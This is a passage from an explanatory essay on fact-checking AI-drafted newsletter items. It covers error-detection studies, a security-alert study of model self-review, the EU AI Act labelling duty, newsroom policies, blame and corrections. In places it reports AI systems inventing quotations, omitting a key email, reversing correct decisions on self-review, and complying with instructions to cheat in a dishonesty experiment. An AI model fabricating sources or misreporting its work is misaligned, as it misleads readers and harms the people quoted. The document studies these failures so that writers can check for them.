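A second reading helps less than the formula implies, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If half of 100 errors are as easy as the wrong digits in the emissions study (82% caught) and half are as hard as the rule-breaking figures (31% caught), one reading leaves 9 easy errors and about 35 hard ones. A second reader with the same abilities would leave about 2 easy errors and 24 hard ones. A writer who rereads her own draft will probably do worse, since she is likely to overlook the same things again. Jain and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Replacing each individual judgement with the majority vote of five or six people raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%.

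Wrong corrections can cancel much of the benefit of review. The 40 claims contain 1.2 errors on average, and a review that catches 70% of them removes about 0.8. If the reviewer also makes 2% of the 38.8 correct claims false, she adds about 0.8 new errors, and the draft is hardly better. She can avoid this by changing a fact only when she has the source in front of her.

None of these figures include omissions, such as the officer's missing request to wait.

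### Whether a second model can check the first

A second model doesn't get tired, and it may be a better checker than the average person. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the Gemini sentences correctly, against 75.1% for individual people. The researchers also ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs to measure its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the least agreement, the majority vote of the human checkers was more accurate than the AI, at 71.3% against 60.5%.

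Leaving those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving the people evidence without verdicts raised it to 91.3%. A writer could easily do something similar by asking a model the same question in several fresh conversations and checking the claims on which the answers differ. Answers that agree can still be wrong, though. Going by the published figures, the AI was wrong about roughly 8% of the sentences on which it was more confident.

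Different models also find different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. All the systems together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

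Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that flagged every sentence might have scored very well. Psychology papers also have a fairly fixed structure, and a reviewer who knows it can sometimes tell that a section is missing. Omissions are probably harder to see in a newsletter item, which has no such template. But a writer can give the checking model the whole email thread along with the draft, so it can compare the two.

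*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026), a study of security alerts, shows that the way a second check is set up can decide whether it helps. Large organisations have software that raises an alert whenever something on their network looks suspicious, and most alerts turn out to be harmless. An analyst, or now a language model, investigates each alert and either closes it or passes it on. As with a discarded email, nobody may look at a closed alert again.

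The researchers tested five common ways of having a model investigate alerts, using 1,247 alerts, of which 225 were part of an attack. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The most successful method simply looked up some evidence and decided, and it missed 40.4% of the attack alerts.

Two of the other methods had the model review its own decision with all its earlier reasoning still in context. In one, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and made 79 right ones wrong. In the other, which had the model write and answer its own checking questions, the review corrected 25 and made 132 right ones wrong. Asking an assistant "are you sure?" at the end of a long conversation is a similar kind of review, so an assistant that changes its answer has not necessarily found a mistake.

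Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that separates these jobs. One model gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. A second looks for faults in that conclusion, using the evidence but not the first model's reasoning. A third decides whether to close the alert, which it may do only if there is positive evidence that the activity is harmless or the search has been thorough enough. On the same alerts, the share of attacks missed fell from 40.4% to 3.1%, or 7 of 225. The system passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, more than any of the five earlier methods, but this was close to the true share of attack alerts, and only about 12 of the alerts passed on were false alarms.

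The study doesn't support crediting the independent reviewer with this improvement. The researchers also ran parts of the system separately on 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks. The evidence-gathering model alone caught 50 of the 54 attacks, as many as the full system, but it raised five false alarms and the full system raised one. In the main test, the third model overruled the first model 31 times, each time dismissing a false alarm, so it caught no attacks that the first model had missed.

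The drop in missed attacks therefore seems to come mainly from how the first model looked for evidence. With the older methods, the model often treated an empty search result as evidence that there was no attack. One method closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, and 30.3% when at least one search found something. The new system treats an empty search as inconclusive, and searches more before closing an alert than before passing it on.

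All of this concerns alerts, whose right answers are in a log file, and nobody has shown that the same arrangement improves prose. But the same mistake with empty searches could easily happen with email. If the housing writer asks whether anyone has corrected the 340 figure, the assistant may search for "correction", find nothing because the officer wrote that he wanted to check, and report that the figure stands.

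Combining several checkers also combines their false alarms. In the same study, the five older methods together caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, far more than the best one alone, but they also raised false alarms on 143 harmless alerts. A writer who runs her draft past five models will have to look into many objections that turn out to be wrong, and she should not accept them all just to be safe.

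### A routine for one newsletter issue

The following steps put the writer's decisions before the model's wherever possible. Some are based on experiments, and others only on reasoning from the known failures.

1. **Choose the items before opening the assistant's list.** The writer notes what she would lead with. Comparing this with the assistant's list can reveal a story that it ranked too low. The evidence is indirect. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an AI when they had to decide for themselves before seeing its advice, but nobody seems to have tested this with newsletters.

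2. **Open every source.** She reads the passage behind each claim and enough around it to see any conditions, and does not accept the assistant's explanation in its place. This catches lost conditions, wrong attributions and details from the wrong part of a thread. The experiments by Irons and by Jain and their colleagues support it directly, since people judged better from the source text than from a model's account of it.

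3. **Search for each quotation in its original.** She treats a quotation she can't find there as invented until she has asked the speaker. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* reports fabricated quotations in several answers about documents that the tools had been given, so the problem isn't limited to web searches. No experiment has measured how many false quotations this step stops. It should work well because an exact search doesn't depend on how alert the writer is.

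4. **Check names, numbers and dates one at a time.** For each number, she also writes down what it counts. Beck and colleagues' results support the plain comparison, which caught about four errors in five. They also show its limit, and asking what a number counts is an untested attempt to improve on the 31%.

5. **Read the sources for what the draft left out.** She lists every condition, deadline and objection in a source and then looks for each one in the draft. She also searches her mailbox by name for the latest message from everyone the issue relies on. That would bring up the planning officer's email on Monday even if the assistant had hidden it and every fact in the draft matched his earlier one. This step rests on reasoning alone. The evidence shows only that omissions get past both people and models, and not that a list would stop them.

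6. **Keep a record.** For each claim she notes the source, when she checked it and what she changed. This catches nothing before publication, but if a reader complains, she can see whether the error was in the source, came from the draft or slipped in during editing. It also tells her which other issues relied on the same source. This too is only reasoned.

Participants in Jain and colleagues' study checked about 25 sentences an hour when they had to search the web, so checking 40 claims would take them a little over an hour and a half. Participants in the emissions study, who already had the source on the screen, took 48 seconds for most tables. At that rate, 40 checks would take about half an hour. A writer who saves her sources as she goes will be closer to half an hour.

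If even that is too much, she can use the full routine only for the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, and look over the rest quickly.

She can also measure how many errors she catches. A colleague plants ten errors in an old issue, changing some numbers and deleting some conditions, and keeps a list of them. She then checks the altered copy against the sources, and the colleague counts how many of each type she found. They use an old issue because an error planted in the current one might end up in print. If she finds seven of the ten, her true catch rate for errors like these could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so she would have to repeat the test a few times.

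## Who answers for the published text: the EU rule and newsroom policies

Even a writer who checks every claim will occasionally publish an error, and someone has to answer for it. Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required publishers to tell readers when a model wrote a text about public affairs, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

### The duty to label and its exemption

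Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to "deployers", people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for professional purposes. They must disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reprints the wording of this exemption.

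The EU amended the AI Act a few days before Article 50(4) began to apply, but left its starting date unchanged. The amending law, known as the Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) replaces paragraph 7 of Article 50, on codes of practice, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, confirms that this is the only change to the article. AI companies got until 2 December to meet a separate duty to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market. Writers and publishers got no extra time, according to the European Commission's page of official answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

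The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are the main source on what counts as review. The Commission approved their content on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. The guidelines are now available on its website in 23 languages. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

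They define human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, which must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, such as whether its sources are trustworthy. Spelling corrections, automated reviews, quick approvals without engaging with the content, and the mere existence of an editorial policy don't count.

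The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the person has approved the text. A writer who approves her draft and then asks the assistant to cut it by a hundred words should read it again. When Claude tightened a paragraph for Shakeel Hashim, it changed "last week" to "recent", which is probably too small a change to matter here, but dropping the condition "provided legal signs off" would be substantive.

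Whoever holds editorial responsibility must also hold ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and their identity and contact details should be easy for readers to find. For a one-person newsletter, a name and an address at the bottom of the page should be enough.

The Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice, which publishers can sign to show that they comply. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* explains that the code covers how to label AI text that nobody has reviewed. Under the guidelines, publishers outside the established media can also use the code to show that their review is good enough. Those who don't sign should be ready to explain how their own measures compare with the code, which is a lot to ask of someone who writes alone.

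### Three writers and the same draft

Suppose three writers each publish an item about the 340 homes from a draft that an assistant wrote. The rule clearly covers this subject. The Commission gives an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision as one example of text that needs a label unless someone has reviewed it.

| Writer | What happens before publication | Enough for the exemption? | Label |
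|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the draft | She changes most sentences and checks the facts | Yes, if she also holds editorial responsibility | Not needed |
| Skims and sends | She reads it in a minute and fixes a typo | No | Needed |
| Publishes automatically | Software sends it without a reader | No | Needed |

The first writer qualifies because she checked the facts. If she had rewritten the whole draft in her own words without opening the planning officer's emails, she would not have met the minimum requirement. A colleague who checked every fact but left the wording untouched would meet it, and could publish the text without a label even though a model had written every sentence. This makes sense if the aim is to have somebody vouch for the content, but it doesn't help readers who want to know whose words they are reading.

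The second writer needs a label, but an outsider would struggle to tell her from a careful writer, since both may publish the same text. She also decides for herself whether she has reviewed the text enough. If an authority asked, almost the only evidence of her review would be a dated list of the sources she opened and the changes she made.

The third writer can't avoid the label by having a second model check the first one's text. The European Commission says that an article edited by another AI system, and checked by a person only for grammar, doesn't qualify for the exemption. In the study by Jain and colleagues, an AI fact-checker judged more sentences correctly than the average person did, so the rule can require a label on the better-checked of two texts. That is partly justified, because a fact-checking program can't be held responsible for what is published.

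The label must appear by the time a reader first sees the text, for example at its start, and the duty applies to each text separately. A single notice on the sign-up page would not be enough, and the guidelines rule out information buried in terms of use.

Article 50(4) covers only text that AI generated or changed. If an assistant hides the officer's email and the writer then types the item herself, it doesn't apply, even though the software determined which emails she saw. The guidelines' definition of review doesn't mention omissions either. A conscientious editor would look for them anyway, but a writer could confirm that the council did give a figure of 340 homes and believe she had done what the law requires.

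### When a personal newsletter falls under the rule

A newsletter written purely as a hobby, such as a retired architect's about his street, is outside the rule because the AI Act exempts people who use AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity". The European Commission reads this narrowly, and treats an activity as professional if the person regularly gains an economic benefit from it or if it belongs to their business, occupation or freelance work. Paid subscriptions would therefore normally bring a newsletter under the rule. A freelance housing reporter who sends hers out free to attract commissions would probably be covered too. It's unclear at what point occasional donations would bring a hobby newsletter under the rule.

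The newsletter also has to count as published, which means a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it. A paywall makes no difference. A message to a small closed group isn't published, and the guidelines exclude groups that are "too small or insignificant" but don't give a number. ARLnow's hundred or so subscribers would be a borderline case if the site were in Europe.

Writers outside the EU can also fall under the rule if they foresee that people in the EU will read the text, as a writer in Manchester with subscribers in Dublin would. When a company is the deployer, its employees are not separately responsible under the rule. A newsletter like Peter Vandermeersch's, which he wrote as a fellow of Mediahuis, would presumably be the company's responsibility today. NRC exposed his invented quotations more than four months before the duty began, and texts already published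 when it began need no label.

National authorities enforce the rule, and anyone can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover. Small businesses face whichever of the two is lower, so the maximum for a newsletter that earns €40,000 a year would be

0.03 × €40,000 = €1,200

The European Commission doesn't count private correspondence as published, so the duty to label doesn't cover an email to a source. It also doesn't cover a news summary that only the user sees. But Article 50(1) requires companies to design AI agents so that people know when they are dealing with one. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the law and the guidance, notes that an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. If the keyboard sale in Toronto had taken place in the EU, that rule would have required Muse to tell the buyer that he was not writing to Matt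 Robb. A reply that the writer has properly reviewed and sent herself needs no such notice.

### What newsroom policies leave to check

Newsrooms had rules on AI well before August 2026, and some are stricter than the law. Mediahuis requires care, human oversight and transparency, but the first two are hard to verify afterwards. Vandermeersch wrote his posts himself, so a human was involved throughout, and he could have believed he was being careful when he trusted the summaries.

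The Danish newspaper Berlingske has a more specific rule. It forbids AI-written articles and requires a journalist to rework whatever a tool produces. If the newspaper keeps the tool's output, an editor can compare it with the article and see how much the journalist changed. But an invented quotation can survive a thorough rewrite, and may even be the only thing the journalist leaves unchanged, because she thinks she has no right to alter it.

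Other publications allow AI drafts. In September 2025, Business Insider told its journalists that they could use AI for a first draft as long as the final work was their own, according to a memo that the media newsletter Status obtained. Fortune has disclosed in notes on some stories that generative AI helped with the initial draft and that an editor verified the information.

| Publication | Requirement | What someone could check afterwards |
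|---|---|---|
| Mediahuis | Care, human oversight and transparency | Whether readers got a disclosure |
| Berlingske | No AI-written articles, and a journalist works over any output | How far the article differs from the output, if both survive |
| Business Insider | The final work must be the journalist's own | Very little, unless the drafts survive |
| Fortune | A note on the story, and an editor verifies the information | The note, but not the verification unless the editor kept a record |

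Mediahuis also required direct quotations to contain the words actually spoken. This older requirement is the easiest of all these rules to enforce. NRC could check compliance by reading the sources and calling the people quoted, but it had no comparable way to measure care.

Compliance with a policy is easier to check if the journalist must record sources, such as a link to the original of each quotation or the email that supports each figure. That takes time, and a tired journalist can paste in links without opening them, just as users approve an agent's requests without reading them. But an editor can open five links at random and see whether they support the text.

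### "My agent didn't flag it"

The law can settle who pays a fine without settling whether the writer did anything wrong. M.G. Siegler joked that "my AI agent didn't flag this" would become a standard excuse. That excuse could be true. The assistant might have hidden the planning officer's email, and the writer might have printed the figure of 340 homes in good faith.

The excuse has some merit, because people normally get less blame for what they didn't know. But the writer chose an arrangement in which she would eventually miss something. She picked the assistant, decided how much mail to read herself and knew that such products make mistakes. Readers can fairly ask why she relied on the assistant for this, although it would be unfair to accuse her of ignoring the officer.

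Whether the writer can be excused for missing the officer's warning depends mostly on how easily she could have found it. She could have searched her mail for his name in a few seconds before publishing his figure, so the excuse is weak. It would be much stronger if the warning had come from a stranger, under a subject line unrelated to housing. She uses an assistant because she can't read everything, and under a standard that forbids any miss, a writer who sorts her own mail and overlooks a message would also be at fault.

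If a human assistant had lost the email, he could have shared the blame, explained himself, apologised and lost his job. Software can't do any of this in a way that means much to the officer. The writer could predict that some emails would go missing, though not which ones. Her case therefore doesn't fit well with the philosopher Andreas Matthias's argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would create cases where nobody could fairly be held responsible, because nobody could predict or control what the machine did.

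The company that makes the assistant may share the blame, particularly if it didn't disclose a known fault or changed the model without telling anyone. Anthropic has openly warned that Duet can misjudge priorities, which makes it harder to blame the company and leaves more of the responsibility with the user.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave differently when they delegate to a machine, though it concerns cheating. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, people saw a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported it themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules, and 12% to 16% were honest when they only had to set it a goal somewhere between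 accuracy and profit.

In studies where people gave instructions in ordinary language, AI models were far more likely than human agents to comply when told to cheat fully. Explicitly forbidding cheating in that task reduced the cheating but usually didn't stop it completely.

These tasks are very different from editing. The participants knew the true number and made money by misreporting it, whereas a newsletter writer usually loses by printing something false and often doesn't know it is false. The experiments don't show that writers become dishonest when a model drafts for them. The effect of vague goals is the finding most likely to apply to writers. Few would ask an assistant to invent a quotation, but many might ask it to "make this livelier" or to find a stronger line from the officer. Such a request leaves the method to the model, and the writer can benefit from the result without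 having asked for anything improper. Nobody seems to have tested this with journalists.

### Whether a label helps the reader

The best argument for disclosing AI use is that readers who don't know about it can't take it into account when deciding how much to trust a text. If a model chose a newsletter's lead story, readers may want to read the newsletter differently, or not at all. The Commission gives similar reasons for the EU rule, including preventing deception and protecting trust in published information.

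However, writers lose some of that trust when they disclose AI use. In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, Toff and Simon (2025) showed Americans news articles with and without a label attributing them to AI. On average, readers found the labelled articles less trustworthy, even though they didn't rate them as less accurate or less fair. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found the same pattern outside journalism in *The transparency dilemma*, a set of 13 experiments. People who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, and those exposed by somebody else lost even more trust. Disclosure therefore has a practical advantage only for writers who expect to be found out.

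Part of the penalty may come from a misunderstanding. For *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) had almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain rate headlines. The label lowered trust in true headlines too, and readers took it to mean that AI had done everything. A writer who used a model only to shorten her own text would therefore lose trust under this label because readers would assume that AI had written it all.

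A label doesn't make the text more accurate, either. Apple's red warning that summaries may change the meaning of headlines was true, but readers couldn't use it to identify which summaries were wrong. If Vandermeersch had put "written with the help of AI" above every post, one of them would still have attributed to Emily Bell something she never said. The label might even have made the problem seem solved.

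The EU exemption takes some account of this, since it encourages publishers to check text instead of just labelling it. But it also gives them a reason to claim they have checked, because they can then drop a label that reduces readers' trust in them. And because reviewed AI text needs no label, readers may wrongly assume that all unlabelled text was written by humans.

A more useful note would describe what the model did and what the writer checked, for example: "An assistant drafted this item from two emails and a council report. I compared the figures with the report." Toff and Simon's results partly support this, since most of the loss of trust disappeared when the article listed the sources used to generate it. Such a list also helps readers who don't care about AI, because they can look up the figures. The list has to be accurate, and an assistant asked to write it could also invent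 sources.

### Corrections and liability

The writer owes her readers and the planning officer a correction whether or not she was to blame for the missing email. She can't change the copies of the newsletter already in people's inboxes, and fixing the online version reaches only those who go back to it, so she should also email the correction. If someone could act on the wrong figure before next Tuesday's issue, she should send the correction soon instead of waiting for that issue. She should also write to anyone she knows has reprinted the item, which Vandermeersch failed to do.

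The correction should give the wrong statement, the right one and, where it matters, how the error arose. The cause usually matters when a model was involved, because other sentences may rely on the same bad summary. Ars Technica named the cause and reviewed its other recent work. But readers learn little from a correction that blames the assistant ("Our AI tool made an error") if nobody compared the draft with the source.

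She also has to correct the assistant's stored notes and her own archive. If either still contains the 340, the assistant may well put the figure back into a draft in March. This step is easy to forget because the correction feels finished once it reaches readers.

A false statement about a person can lead to a defamation claim. The law varies between countries, but someone who repeats a defamatory statement can generally be liable for it even if another person made it first. There is little reason to expect more leniency when a model wrote the first version. In England, a publisher can defend itself by showing that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest. Whether that belief was reasonable depends partly on the checks the publisher made, so publishing an AI summary unchecked would weaken this defence.

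In a US case, ChatGPT generated a claim for the journalist Frederick Riehl that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl checked the claim, found it was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court ruled against him in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had displayed a warning about possible errors and Riehl had not believed the claim. A newsletter that printed the accusation as fact could hardly use either point in its defense.

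Publishers can also be held responsible for text that software publishes automatically. In February 2024 a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information site responsible for a false notice that a company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. Software had produced the notice by matching official records to the wrong company. The court did not accept that the lack of human involvement freed the site from responsibility. A writer who sends out an AI-drafted newsletter without reading it could expect a similar ruling.
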